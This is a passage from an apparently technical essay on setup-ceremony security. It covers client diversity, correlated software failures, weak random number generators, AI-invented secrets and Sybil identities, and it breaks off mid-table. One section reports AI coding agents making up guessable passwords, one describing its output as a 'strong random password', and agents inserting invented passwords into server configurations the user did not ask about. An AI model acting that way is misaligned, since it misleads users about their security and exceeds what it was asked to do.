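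The organisers of Ethereum's KZG ceremony tried to avoid depending on one program. In its *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline*, the Ethereum Foundation offered grants of up to $10,000 for new clients, the programs participants use to contribute. It asked for "non-correlated characteristics", such as different programming languages and different libraries for elliptic-curve arithmetic.

The Ethereum Foundation later listed seven command-line clients and three browser interfaces. They look less varied when sorted by library than when listed by name.

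| Library | Command-line clients | Browser interfaces | Library audit listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| blst | 4 (C++, C#, Go, Java) | none | yes |
| gnark-crypto | 1 (Go) | 1 | yes |
| Arkworks | none | 2 versions of the official page | no |
| kilic | 1 (Go) | none | no |
| noble-curves | 1 (JavaScript) | none | no |

Four of the seven command-line clients used blst. Different people wrote them in four different languages, but a flaw in blst, such as using only part of each secret number, could have affected them all. The developer of *cpp-kzg-ceremony-client* chose C++ for diversity, having seen clients only in Go, Rust and Java, but the client still used blst. Its documentation states the guarantee better than most, saying that the ceremony needs "one honest person using one honest client", meaning a client without bugs or unwanted behaviour.

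Contributions that look different can also run the same code. The company Cryptosat made its contribution aboard a satellite, and the Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Special Contributions* (2023) records that it used *go-kzg-ceremony-client* with gnark-crypto. *KZG Ceremony client with all the features you never wanted*, a comic browser interface, credits the same Go client for its computation and the official page for its entropy-gathering code. A bug in that entropy code could therefore have affected both browser interfaces, even though they used different libraries.

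The official web page was the easiest route for most people, since it needed no installation. The developer of *eth-kzg-ceremony-alt*, one of the Go clients, wrote it as an alternative because they expected most contributions to come from the official code. Nobody seems to have published figures that would confirm this. The Ethereum Foundation counted contributions by how people signed in (132,021 with an Ethereum address and 9,395 with GitHub), but not by client or library. The transcript gives little indication of which software people used, because a valid update looks much the same whichever program computed it.

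Usage shares matter less here than they would for a majority vote. Even if the official page produced 99.9% of the 141,416 contributions, about 141 would have come from something else, and one honest contribution among those would be enough to keep the ceremony secure. Knowing the shares would still help show how many people an attacker had left to deal with after breaking the popular programs. When the Ethereum Foundation announced the ceremony, it said that to break it, every participant would have to collude "or there would have to be a bug in every single implementation". But flaws in just Arkworks, blst and gnark-crypto would be enough if the few people who used the other two libraries were all careless or dishonest.

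The organisers' second defence was the special contributions, fourteen elaborate performances for which they set aside part of April 2023. The Ethereum Foundation said it included them partly to guard against a failure in the official page's entropy generation. Participants drew randomness from sources such as a marble machine, lightning and a chemical explosion, and at least two used newly written clients. The unusual randomness helps only if the client uses it, so a performance with a popular client still depends on that client.

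Two firms audited the official software. SECBIT Labs checked whether the cryptographic code used by the server and the participants matched the specification. Sigma Prime mainly checked that the server would not exclude people, mishandle the queue or crash. Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) found, among other problems, that the software mishandled decoding errors from the blst library. Even when a library works correctly, the program using it can cause trouble by ignoring the errors it returns, so auditing the library alone is not enough.

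Whoever runs a web page can change its code at any time. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the latest version of the official interface differed in minor ways from the one Sigma Prime had audited. The Foundation also published the audited version at an address derived from a hash of its contents, so visitors there could be sure of getting the audited code, much as a reproducible build lets people check a downloaded program.

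### Election trustees with borrowed machines

Elections with encrypted ballots often rely on a similar guarantee. Several trustees each generate a part of the decryption key, and in the simplest version nobody can read individual votes without every part. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira found in *REACTIVE* that trustees in real elections typically all use the same software, usually on machines that the organisers give them.

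In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees for a 2022 election in which voters cast 113 ballots with the system. The trustees used devices with software already installed. Afterwards, the devices and thumb drives with copies of the keys went into safes that the election administrator controlled. The trustees therefore added very little protection against the administrator, who was best placed to misuse the keys.

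Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for Swiss government elections, holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems (Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows). This protects against an attack on any one operating system. The cantons hold more keys, but Benaloh and colleagues could not establish whether the cantons' voting software, operating systems and hardware also came from Swiss Post.

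The Belgian university UCLouvain took a simpler approach in a university election. Its trustees used laptops without hard disks or network connections, and a key-generation program that was apparently short enough for experts to review during the meeting. Benaloh and colleagues note that the simplest protocol for generating a shared key takes about a dozen lines of Python. Shared software is less of a problem when the participants or their advisers can read all of it, though this program ran on Linux and a Python interpreter, which were far longer.

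An organiser can also have a well-meant reason to weaken the software. If a volunteer trustee loses a key and nobody can count the votes, people are likely to blame the organiser rather than the trustee. Benaloh and colleagues point out that this gives the organiser a strong incentive to alter the program so that it quietly keeps copies of every key. They would prefer trustees to bring their own devices and software from sources they trust, but know of no election where this happens.

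### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Even if all participants used their own software, their programs might contain the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of this in 1986. As Ron and colleagues summarise it, 27 students at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

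Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and asked each one to write a program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. Most of the rejected configurations produced no program or one that crashed, and only four were rejected for wrong answers.

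The earlier comparison of 429 joint failures with the 115.36 expected under independence understates the dependence, because most of the expected joint failures involve one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Within each language, there were 419 joint failures, compared with between 3 and 24 expected under independence.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the other 21 all failed on the same 419 inputs and two more shared ten failures of their own. With that pattern, 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would have at least one majority failure, and the average across all groups would be 130.99 majority failures, which both match the paper's results.

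The main cause was a geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. Programs by different agents in all three languages had errors on these conditions.

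Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which every agent shared. That explanation fits some of the smaller faults. For example, the specification does not say how to compare angles when rounding matters, and two reasonable methods can give different answers. But the circle conditions are hard rather than ambiguous, and the popular shortcut is wrong. A clearer specification might have warned the agents about the shortcut, but they would still have found the same part of the task difficult, which is the kind of dependence that Eckhardt and Lee's model describes.

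A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, chosen partly because their specifications were precise and allowed only one correct behaviour. The models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers removed solutions that failed three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. In about 66% of pairs, the two solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, this was true of 72% of pairs.

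They also measured how much a majority vote improved on the average solution, as a fraction of the improvement it would have made if the solutions had failed independently.

| How the group was chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

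Voting therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain. With five programs, it raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of model mattered most, and the prompt hardly mattered. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs. The study did not include the most capable models of 2026. Among the models it tested, the stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, so current models might do better. However, repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

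Programs that fail on different tests can also have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them relied on the same bad idea of looking at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Counting distinct failure patterns would have made these solutions look much more diverse than they were.

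The two teams draw different practical conclusions. Nogueira and colleagues advise engineers to test the strongest single model before paying for several, since no combination in their study beat it. Ron and colleagues consider N-version programming with agents worthwhile despite the shared failures, because voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, and 68% of the groups of three never failed. In 1997, Les Hatton made a similar case for programs written by people. The results are compatible, since a group can be much better than its average member and still no better than its best one. An engineer who can reliably identify the best program may not need the others, but participants in a ceremony can't identify it because they cannot observe whether a program kept its secret.

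### When only one program has to be right

Both studies focus on majority votes, which fail more easily than a one-honest guarantee. The pattern of failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues also shows how often every program in a group was wrong.

| Programs used | Mean failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 387.44 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 130.99 |
| Three programs, all wrong | about 20 |

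The last figure follows from the 18 programs that shared 419 failures. They form 816 groups of three in which all three programs fail on those 419 inputs, and averaging over all 17,296 possible groups gives 19.8 shared failures per group. Independence would predict practically none, so multiplying failure probabilities badly underestimates how often all three programs fail together. Even so, three programs are still about twenty times better than one.

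The chance that every program in a group fails drops quickly as the group grows. If an attacker could supply one of the 419 bad inputs, three programs picked at random from the 48 would all fail about one time in 21. Five would all fail one time in 200, and ten about one time in 150,000. Any group of 19 would include at least one program that got the answer right. On these inputs Q was 18/48, or 0.375, well below 1, the value at which adding programs would not help. Nogueira and colleagues report results only for pairs and votes, which don't show how often every solution to a problem failed at once.

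Ceremony organisers should be careful about applying these numbers to their own ceremonies, because each agent wrote a whole program, whereas the KZG client developers wrote their own code around a few existing libraries. A flaw in blst would have affected four of the seven command-line clients, no matter how independently their developers had worked.

Testing is also much weaker in a ceremony. Ron and colleagues had a reference program that gave the right answer for every input, and they used 200 tests to remove the worst candidate programs before the experiment. In a ceremony, checks on the transcript catch arithmetic faults, because the server rejects an update from a client that computes the wrong powers. But a client that picks its secret from only a few thousand possibilities passes every check, and so do a hundred clients with the same fault. The faults that survive are therefore concentrated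 in the code that picks the secret, which is the most important part of the program, and no experiment has measured how often separately written clients share them.

These experiments also measured only accidental mistakes. Separate programs may protect better against deliberate flaws, because an attacker who wants a backdoor in ten programs has to get it past ten groups of developers. He can avoid most of that work if all ten programs rely on the same library.

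## Shared randomness and hardware

A client usually gets its random bits from the operating system, which collects them from events such as the timing of keystrokes and often from an instruction built into the processor. Participants who run different clients may therefore depend on the same operating system or chip for their secrets.

### Why weak secrets do not add up

An attacker can use each participant's published h^t to test guesses at her secret separately. For N secrets of k bits each, he therefore needs at most N × 2^k guesses, not the 2^(kN) it could take if he had to guess them all together.

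The attack takes even less computation when all participants use the same h. If everyone's secret comes from the same 2^k possibilities, the attacker calculates h^t for each possibility once, stores the results in a table, and looks up every participant's published value. The look-ups take almost no time, so the attack takes about 2^k calculations however many participants there are.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all have generators that can only produce 5 or 9, and let h be 2 in the same small group as before. The attacker's table has two entries, 2⁵ = 9 and 2⁹ = 6 modulo 23. If the three publish 6, 9 and 6, the attacker can look up their numbers, which are 9, 5 and 9. He then multiplies them to get the combined secret, 405, or 9 modulo 11, without trying the eight possible combinations.

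Suppose that 1,000 participants each have a 27-bit secret, which is one estimate of the entropy in passwords that an AI model makes up. Each secret has 134 million possible values. Searching for each secret separately takes at most 134 billion guesses, or about 2^37, while using a shared table takes 134 million. If the entropy added up across participants, there would be 2^27,000 combinations, and it would be easier to attack the group itself.

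The following times assume a single processor core that tests 10,000 guesses a second.

| Entropy of each secret | One table for everyone | 1,000 separate searches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7 minutes | 29 hours |
| 27 bits | 3.7 hours | 155 days |
| 40 bits | 3.5 years | 3,500 years |

An attacker can rent thousands of cores, so even 40 bits is far too few. If a protocol did not publish h^t, the attacker could compare the lists before and after each turn instead, but would have to search separately for each participant because each turn starts from a different list.

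He does need every secret, though, so weak randomness threatens a large ceremony mainly when it has a common cause.

### Repeated secrets and guessable secrets

Whether it is a problem for two participants to draw the same number depends on how the protocol combines their numbers. Some protocols use XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If Ana and Ben both contribute 1011, the result is 0000, so their contributions cancel out.

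A setup ceremony multiplies the numbers instead, so N copies of t give t^N, which is still hard to guess if t is. The number of possible values falls to (q − 1)/gcd(N, q − 1), where q is the order of the group and gcd is the greatest common divisor. A thousand copies therefore reduce the possibilities by a factor of at most 1,000, a loss of about ten bits from the roughly 255 in Ethereum's group, which hardly matters. But the thousand participants protect the ceremony no better than one person would, and if any of them leaks the number, all their contributions are exposed.

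A guessable secret is dangerous even if nobody else drew the same one, and it is harder to notice than a repeated secret. A repeat is visible in the transcript because the same h^t appears twice, but a thousand 27-bit secrets (134 million possibilities) would contain a repeat only about one time in 270. A ceremony with 141,416 contributions, as many as Ethereum's, would have about 75 repeated pairs with 27-bit secrets and probably none with 40-bit secrets. Searching a transcript for repeats can therefore reveal only very weak generators.

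### Generators with too few possible outputs

In September 2006, the developers of Debian, a popular version of Linux, changed their copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL to silence warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. As Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain in *When Private Keys are Public*, the modified random number generator recorded how many random bytes it received but ignored their values. Almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, which Linux assigns to each running program and which had 32,768 possible values. Allowing for differences between computers, there were 294,912 possible keys of each length, or about 18 bits of entropy. An attacker could generate them all within hours or days. Ceremony secrets are quicker to test, and at the speed assumed above, testing that many would take half a minute.

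The flaw went unnoticed for 20 months. Weimer (2008) announced it for Debian in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* and told users to replace every key they had made with the faulty versions. In this case, using a different library did protect people. Keys made with GnuPG or GnuTLS, two other cryptographic programs, were safe even on the same computers, because the fault was in OpenSSL's own generator and not in the operating system.

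Installing the corrected library did not repair existing keys. Yilek and colleagues found 751 web servers with weak keys in the days after the announcement, and 30% of them were still vulnerable almost six months later. Ceremony participants would be worse off, since they cannot replace a contribution once others have built on it. The organisers would have to add new contributions and persuade everyone to switch to the new parameters.

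Other generators fail only some of the time. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, collected public keys from across the internet and looked for RSA keys that shared a factor. An RSA key is the product of two secret primes and is normally infeasible to factor. But if two keys share one prime, anyone can find it by calculating their greatest common divisor. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. With about $5 of computing, the researchers compared 11 million keys and obtained the private keys of 0.50% of the servers that offered encrypted web connections.

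Nearly all the vulnerable machines that Heninger and colleagues investigated were routers, firewalls and similar devices, which typically make their keys the first time they start up. The researchers imitated such a device by switching off several of Linux's entropy sources on an ordinary computer. They started it 1,000 times and read its random number generator when a remote-login server would normally start. The output was entirely predictable. Two devices in this state can produce the same first prime but different second primes, because OpenSSL also mixes in the time and the clock may tick before one of them has found its second prime. In the worst case, a line of IBM management cards, all 576 cards had keys made from just nine primes, so only 36 different keys were possible.

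Linux's developers later fixed the start-up problem, but *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, a follow-up study by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, found that many devices still used weak keys. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* found that, of 75 million keys collected from the internet, one in 172 shared a factor with another. In a sample of 100 million from public certificate logs, which contain far fewer keys from such devices, only five were breakable in this way.

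Ceremony participants recreate some of these conditions on purpose. A newly started computer with no network connection, no hard disk and a read-only system disc has fewer unpredictable events to draw on, and no entropy saved from an earlier session. Typing helps, because Linux draws entropy from the timing of keystrokes, so Peter Todd's key-mashing in 2016 may have been useful even if the ceremony program ignored what he typed. Heninger and colleagues saw no reason to doubt most keys that people generate interactively on ordinary computers.

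An unattended AI agent that starts a fresh copy of a rented server, contributes and shuts down would generate keys soon after the machine starts. Some researchers had worried about cloud computers because they start in a state that an attacker may know. Yilek and colleagues were less concerned because their data suggested that people do not usually generate keys that early, but this reason does not apply to such an agent.

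### Faulty and malicious chips

A flaw in chips made by Infineon shows that a good random number generator is not enough. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that the chips' software library built every RSA prime in the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first n primes. M is public and almost as long as p, so the only secrets are the much smaller numbers k and a. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of entropy, and its structure makes the key much easier to factor than that figure suggests. According to *ROCA* (2017), the team's public announcement, breaking a 2048-bit key cost between $20,000 and $40,000. The generator on the chip worked properly, but the library did not make good use of its output.

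The flaw would not have affected a setup ceremony directly, because participants do not need primes, and Nemec and colleagues found nothing wrong with the elliptic-curve keys from the same library. It still matters for choosing hardware, because two participants who deliberately bought different brands of computer could have ended up with the same faulty library. Infineon's chips were inside other companies' products, and HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all released updates. The affected devices had also passed two demanding security certifications, and the researchers estimated there were at least tens of millions of them.

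In October 2025, AMD confirmed a fault in RDSEED, an instruction on its Zen 5 processors that returns a random value and sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms returned zero too often while signalling success, but the 64-bit form was unaffected.

AMD suggested that programs use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, treat zero as a failure and try again, or stop using the instruction. It released corrected processor code for its EPYC 9005 server chips on 28 October. In November and December it sent firmware fixes for other products to computer manufacturers, so owners still had to install an update. Linux developers added a check for the corrected processor code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68313* lists the kernels in versions 7 to 10 of its Linux system as affected, with fixes deferred. Red Hat considers the effect on its products limited to availability, but the general vulnerability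 record also lists risks to confidentiality and integrity.

AMD's bulletin does not give the rate of false zeros. Suppose half the values were zero, and a client made each secret by hashing eight 32-bit values from RDSEED. About 3.5% of participants would get seven or eight zeros, leaving at most about 2^35 possible secrets. Everyone else would have at least 64 random bits. The shared failure probability Q would therefore be far below 1, and a large ceremony would probably still be secure. Clients that combine several sources of randomness would be safer still.

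A malicious chip maker could do far more damage by building a generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key only the maker knows, and returns the results. The output would pass every statistical test, but the maker could reproduce it. Every participant with that chip would fail, unless her client also used another source of randomness.

### When AI agents invent their secrets

A language model chooses each piece of text from many options, some much more probable than others. If an AI agent makes up a secret this way instead of calling a random number generator, the secret can look random but be easy to guess.

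For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 fresh conversations. The company got only 30 distinct passwords, and one 16-character password appeared 18 times. Popular strength calculators rated a typical example at about 100 bits of entropy.

Irregular estimated the real entropy by measuring how much each character position varied across the 50 passwords and summing the results. This gave about 27 bits, compared with 98 for 16 characters chosen at random from a set of 70. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it used the probabilities that the model assigned to each character while writing one 20-character password. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length. At one position, the model gave the character "2" a probability of 99.7%.

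These figures do not directly measure how hard it would be to break a ceremony. Adding up the positions ignores dependence between characters, which tends to make the estimate too high. On the other hand, an attacker has to find every participant's secret, including the rarest. In Irregular's sample, 26 of the 50 passwords appeared only once, which suggests that the next one would have been new about half the time. To have an even chance of finding the secrets of 1,000 such participants, an attacker would need a table that covered 99.93% of what the model produces. The attacker could build it by repeatedly asking the same model for passwords, but Irregular did not measure how many would be needed.

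Using several models would not help much. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the letter v, and Gemini 3 Flash's had their own common patterns, but an attacker could make a separate table for each model, and five tables would take about five times as much work as one.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common, does not solve the problem either. The same password appeared in all ten attempts at temperature zero and still appeared in two of ten at 1.0, Claude's maximum.

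Agents that can run commands can use a proper random generator instead of inventing a password, and some did. Asked to "generate" a password, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically ran *openssl rand*. When Irregular changed the word to "suggest", the agent made one up. Google's Gemini-CLI behaved similarly. Claude Code with the older Opus 4.5 usually invented its passwords, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex did so several times, once reasoning that the result was a "strong random password". Agents also put invented passwords into server configurations when the user had not mentioned passwords.

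An agent that runs an ordinary ceremony client avoids this problem because the client generates the secret. The risk is higher if the agent writes its own client or supplies the only entropy. A secret invented by the model also passes through the computers of the company that runs the model. Gemini 3 Pro's output included a warning not to use its password for this reason. Irregular thought the warning misrepresented the risk, because the password was weak anyway, but the concern is serious for a ceremony because the contribution is no longer honest if the company logs the secret.

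Later tests found similar biases in other models. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" to coin-toss requests in English but leaned towards heads in French. Most models, however, produced nearly uniform four-digit PINs, though even a perfectly random PIN has only 13 bits of entropy. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 in September, with 200 fresh requests each, and reported that their choices of six numbers from 49 were concentrated. The biases differ enough between models that *FLIPS* (2026) uses them as fingerprints.

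*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that powerful models could produce reasonably good random numbers if they used tools or worked through a generator's algorithm step by step. But such an algorithm only expands a starting value, the seed, into a longer sequence. If the model invents a 20-bit seed, an attacker has about a million sequences to check, however random each one looks. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), which has models compare two seeds they generate to reduce bias, warns that someone who knows the prompt could predict those seeds. So passing a test for even coverage is not evidence that a secret is hard to guess.

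### Mixing several sources

A participant who combines several sources of randomness has a one-honest guarantee within her own setup. If her client hashes three values, a, b and c, into one secret, an attacker who knows b and c still has to guess a.

This reasoning assumes that the bad sources cannot see the good sources' values before choosing their own. Suppose the client combines three values with XOR, and an attacker controls the source that supplies c. The attacker first reads a = 1011 and b = 0110, which combine to 1101. If he wants the secret to be 0001, he supplies c = 1100 and gets it, even though a and b were perfectly random.

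A good hash function makes this much harder, because the source cannot work backwards from the result. Like the last participant in a ceremony, it has to try one value after another. A million attempts would let it fix only about 20 bits, leaving about 235 unknown in Ethereum's group.

The order in which the client collects the values also matters. If it reads the processor's random number before the participant rolls her dice, the processor cannot choose its number to suit the dice. However, the processor also computes the hash, so a malicious one could more simply replace the finished secret. The participant therefore still depends on the computer that mixes the values, even though mixing removes her dependence on any single source.

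Some clients also offer public randomness. The popular Go client described in *Ethereum EIP-4844 Powers of Tau ceremony client* always uses Go's secure random number generator. Users can also add a value from drand, a network that regularly publishes random numbers, or the contents of any web address.

An attacker can read drand's values too, so they add no entropy against him, but they do make his work less reusable. Two participants with the same weak seed get different secrets if they use different drand values, and he needs a new table for each value. With 1,000 participants and 27-bit seeds, this could raise the number of calculations he needs from 134 million back to 134 billion. Public randomness can prevent accidental repeats, but it does not make a guessable secret safe. The same applies to a public web page, the example in the client's documentation. A web address helps more if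 it leads to something private, such as the participant's own sensor.

### Dice, explosions and new computers

Physical sources can supply entropy that does not come from the computer's own generator. In *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions*, Beekhuizen and Van Epps (2023) describe how the people who made the fourteen special contributions to Ethereum's ceremony collected their entropy.

Dice are the easiest source to analyse. A fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per roll, so 99 rolls are enough for a full-strength secret in Ethereum's group. Even a badly loaded die is useful. If it lands on six half the time, an attacker's best guess at 100 independent rolls is right with probability 2^−100. Justin Florentine built a sealed dice tower for the ceremony, with a camera that read each roll during a tabletop game. He collected 1,024 bits this way and then burned the memory card.

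One participating team set off four pounds of explosive and measured the tremor with a seismic sensor. Matt DesLauriers recorded radio noise from lightning on the south coast of England. Others used a marble machine with 23 sensors, the fizz of Belgian beer, and a cat playing with a ball containing a motion sensor.

An event can be unpredictable without being secret. Forty people attended the New York recording of an album that was used as entropy for four contributions, and anyone there could have recorded it too. A second microphone would not pick up exactly the same noise, so an attacker would still have to guess the fine detail of the original file, but not all the information in that file counts as entropy. The cat's ball sent its measurements over Wi-Fi, where an eavesdropper might have intercepted them. With dice rolled in a closed room, it is easier to establish who could have seen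 the results.

Twelve of the fourteen performances used the same Go client and its gnark-crypto library, so a flaw in how that client mixed its inputs could have affected all twelve. The four laptops at the album recording all ran the same operating system, Tails.

A participant who types in her dice rolls cannot easily tell whether the client used them, because the client also adds its own random bits. If it used only the dice, she could enter the same rolls into two separately written programs and check that both produced the same h^t. But the built-in generator would then no longer protect her if her dice were bad or someone saw the rolls. The Go client's developer published a similar test for the arithmetic, with fixed secrets and known results, but it cannot show whether a program chooses its own secrets well.

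Buying a computer of a random model from a random shop at the last minute makes it difficult for an attacker to tamper with a particular participant's machine, because the attacker has to know which one she will use. It does nothing about a fault in every chip of a given design. A thousand people who each picked a Zen 5 computer from a random shop in 2025 would all have had the same faulty instruction.

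Participants need chips from different makers, and ideally of different ages, to protect against a fault in the design. One team in Ethereum's ceremony used a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer already several years old. Its maker could not have designed a backdoor for a ceremony that nobody had yet planned, but a general weakness in its random number generator would have been as dangerous as in a new machine.

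## One operator behind many participants

If one person runs a thousand participants in a ceremony, they protect it no better than one participant would, even if they all use different software, chips and random number generators. Participants that one party controls but presents as separate are called Sybil identities. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on how computers on a network could detect them.

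In a common-mode failure, participants who may all mean well fail because of a defect they share. With Sybil identities, one operator controls several participants and can choose to keep all their secrets, without any bug. Using different software and hardware doesn't prevent this. She could run all seven command-line clients from Ethereum's KZG ceremony on seven brands of computer and still be a minimal cut set on her own.

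Suppose m independent operators control N participants, and each operator has probability p of failing, in which case all her participants fail too. The probability that everyone fails is then p^m, not p^N. With p = 0.5, a thousand participants under ten operators all fail about one time in a thousand, the same as ten independent participants would.

### What a stranger can prove

Douceur distinguishes entities, the real parties on a network, from the identities they present. An honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty one may present many. In his model, every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and public-key cryptography prevents identity theft. Real networks give honest users fewer guarantees, so an attack that works in the model should also work in practice.

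The verifier is the computer that has to tell identities apart. It can ask a trusted authority, run its own tests, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four lemmas about what tests and vouching can achieve without an authority.

A test can prove that two strangers are separate people only if it requires something that one of them could not do alone. The verifier might send each identity a random value y and ask for values x and z such that a hash of x, y and z ends in n zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the work, but the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve in time. By Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can pass as ρ identities. If an old laptop must be able to pass, someone with 500 times its computing power can pass as 500 people. The same limit applies to tests of storage, which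 make each identity keep a large amount of unique data, and tests of communication, which accept only replies that arrive within a short window.

By Lemma 2, a single attacker can present any number of identities unless the verifier tests them all simultaneously, because he can finish one test and use the same machine for the next. Setup ceremonies have this weakness by design, since participants take turns. Contributions to the KZG ceremony arrived about every two minutes on average, so the computing work alone was no evidence that more than one laptop took part. Storage tests are a partial exception because the verifier can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but honest participants then have to give up most of their disk space for as long as the test lasts.

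Vouching makes matters worse if the verifier accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch. By Lemma 3, q attackers can then introduce unlimited false identities. Fewer attackers can do the same if their combined resources match those of q minimal computers plus one more for each attacker. For example, if q is 3, two attackers with the combined power of five minimal computers can always pass at least three tests between them. The two extra units allow for rounding, since a machine 2.5 times as powerful as the minimum passes only two tests. The attackers can then use their three accepted identities to vouch for as many others as they like.

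Lemma 4 shows that honest participants who vouch for others must also coordinate when they test newcomers. Suppose there are 100 of them, q (the number of vouchers needed) is 5, and they test at different times. An attacker with one minimally capable computer can show a different identity to each of twenty groups of five, and each group will vouch for the one it saw, giving the attacker twenty accepted identities. A system that can tolerate faults in a third of its identities then tolerates them in only a sixtieth of its entities.

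These results don't apply to a central authority, because it can use information from outside the network. A passport office, for instance, can look at the person who is applying. Douceur points out that some systems depend on an authority implicitly. A system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and a seemingly unrelated change in how computers get addresses can remove the protection. An authority also brings back the problem that ceremonies were meant to solve, because everyone has to trust it not to issue itself false identities.

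Douceur's conditions for safety without an authority are nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and a requirement that each identity have more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks of strangers. One objection is that the result does not apply to small groups whose members know one another, such as the six participants in Zcash's first ceremony. Another is that where Lemma 1 is the only problem, the attacker gets a limited number of identities and must spend resources on them, which Douceur acknowledges some systems can tolerate.

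### Distance as evidence

Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, object that Douceur's model leaves out location. They also argue that a verifier often needs to know only that a group of identities includes a certain number of distinct entities, not which ones they are. A verifier rarely needs to know, they say, whether two particular identities are distinct.

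The basic example uses two honest computers, called beacons, that measure how quickly others reply to them. Suppose beacons A and B are 10,000 km apart and signals travel 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in optical fibre. An attacker 2,000 km from A is at least 8,000 km from B, so his replies to B take at least 80 milliseconds for the round trip. He can delay a reply to seem further away, but he cannot make it arrive sooner. He also cannot reply in advance, because each beacon's message includes a random string that the reply must repeat. Any identity that replies to B in under 50 milliseconds must be within 5,000 km of B, so it cannot be his.

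If there is only one attacker, in one place, a ceremony with one participant close to A and another close to B has at least one participant who is not the attacker. The method requires distances that at least roughly obey the triangle inequality, participants who do not move, and periods when the network is reliable. Bazzi and Konjevod extend it to handle some dishonest beacons and colluding participants.

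However, reply times show where a machine is, but not who owns it. An operator who rents a server near each beacon would pass as two participants, and two honest participants whose machines are close together might count as one. The method is therefore more useful for storing copies of a file on separate machines than for finding people who will not conspire.

### Harmless in a ceremony, decisive in a vote

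Suppose Ben makes an honest contribution and Ana makes a thousand under false names. Her thousand numbers multiply to a single number, which she could have contributed in one turn, so she still can't work out the combined secret without Ben's number.

A majority vote is secure only if honest participants outnumber false identities. An attacker with 101 false identities decides the outcome against 100 honest people, even if nobody else fails. A ceremony, by contrast, can survive any proportion of false identities as long as one contribution is honest.

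False identities make a ceremony's headcount unreliable, because an observer who sees a thousand names cannot tell whether they belong to a thousand people or one.

Fake identities can also do direct harm by keeping honest people out. Suppose organisers draw six participants at random from 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are honest and 900 are fake identities created by one attacker. There is a 53% chance that no honest applicant gets a place. Even with unlimited places, a long queue can make honest volunteers give up.

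### Repeat contributors to the KZG ceremony

Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Content*, the text for the ceremony's sign-in page, asked visitors to sign in with an Ethereum account that had sent at least three transactions, to "ensure you are a unique human". The rule could not ensure this, because one person can hold any number of Ethereum accounts. Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023) gave a more modest reason, preventing spam, and put the threshold at four transactions. People could also sign in with GitHub.

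The organisers changed the threshold several times to suit their needs. Only transactions sent before the ceremony opened counted, so nobody could create the required history later.

| Period in 2023 | Earlier transactions required |
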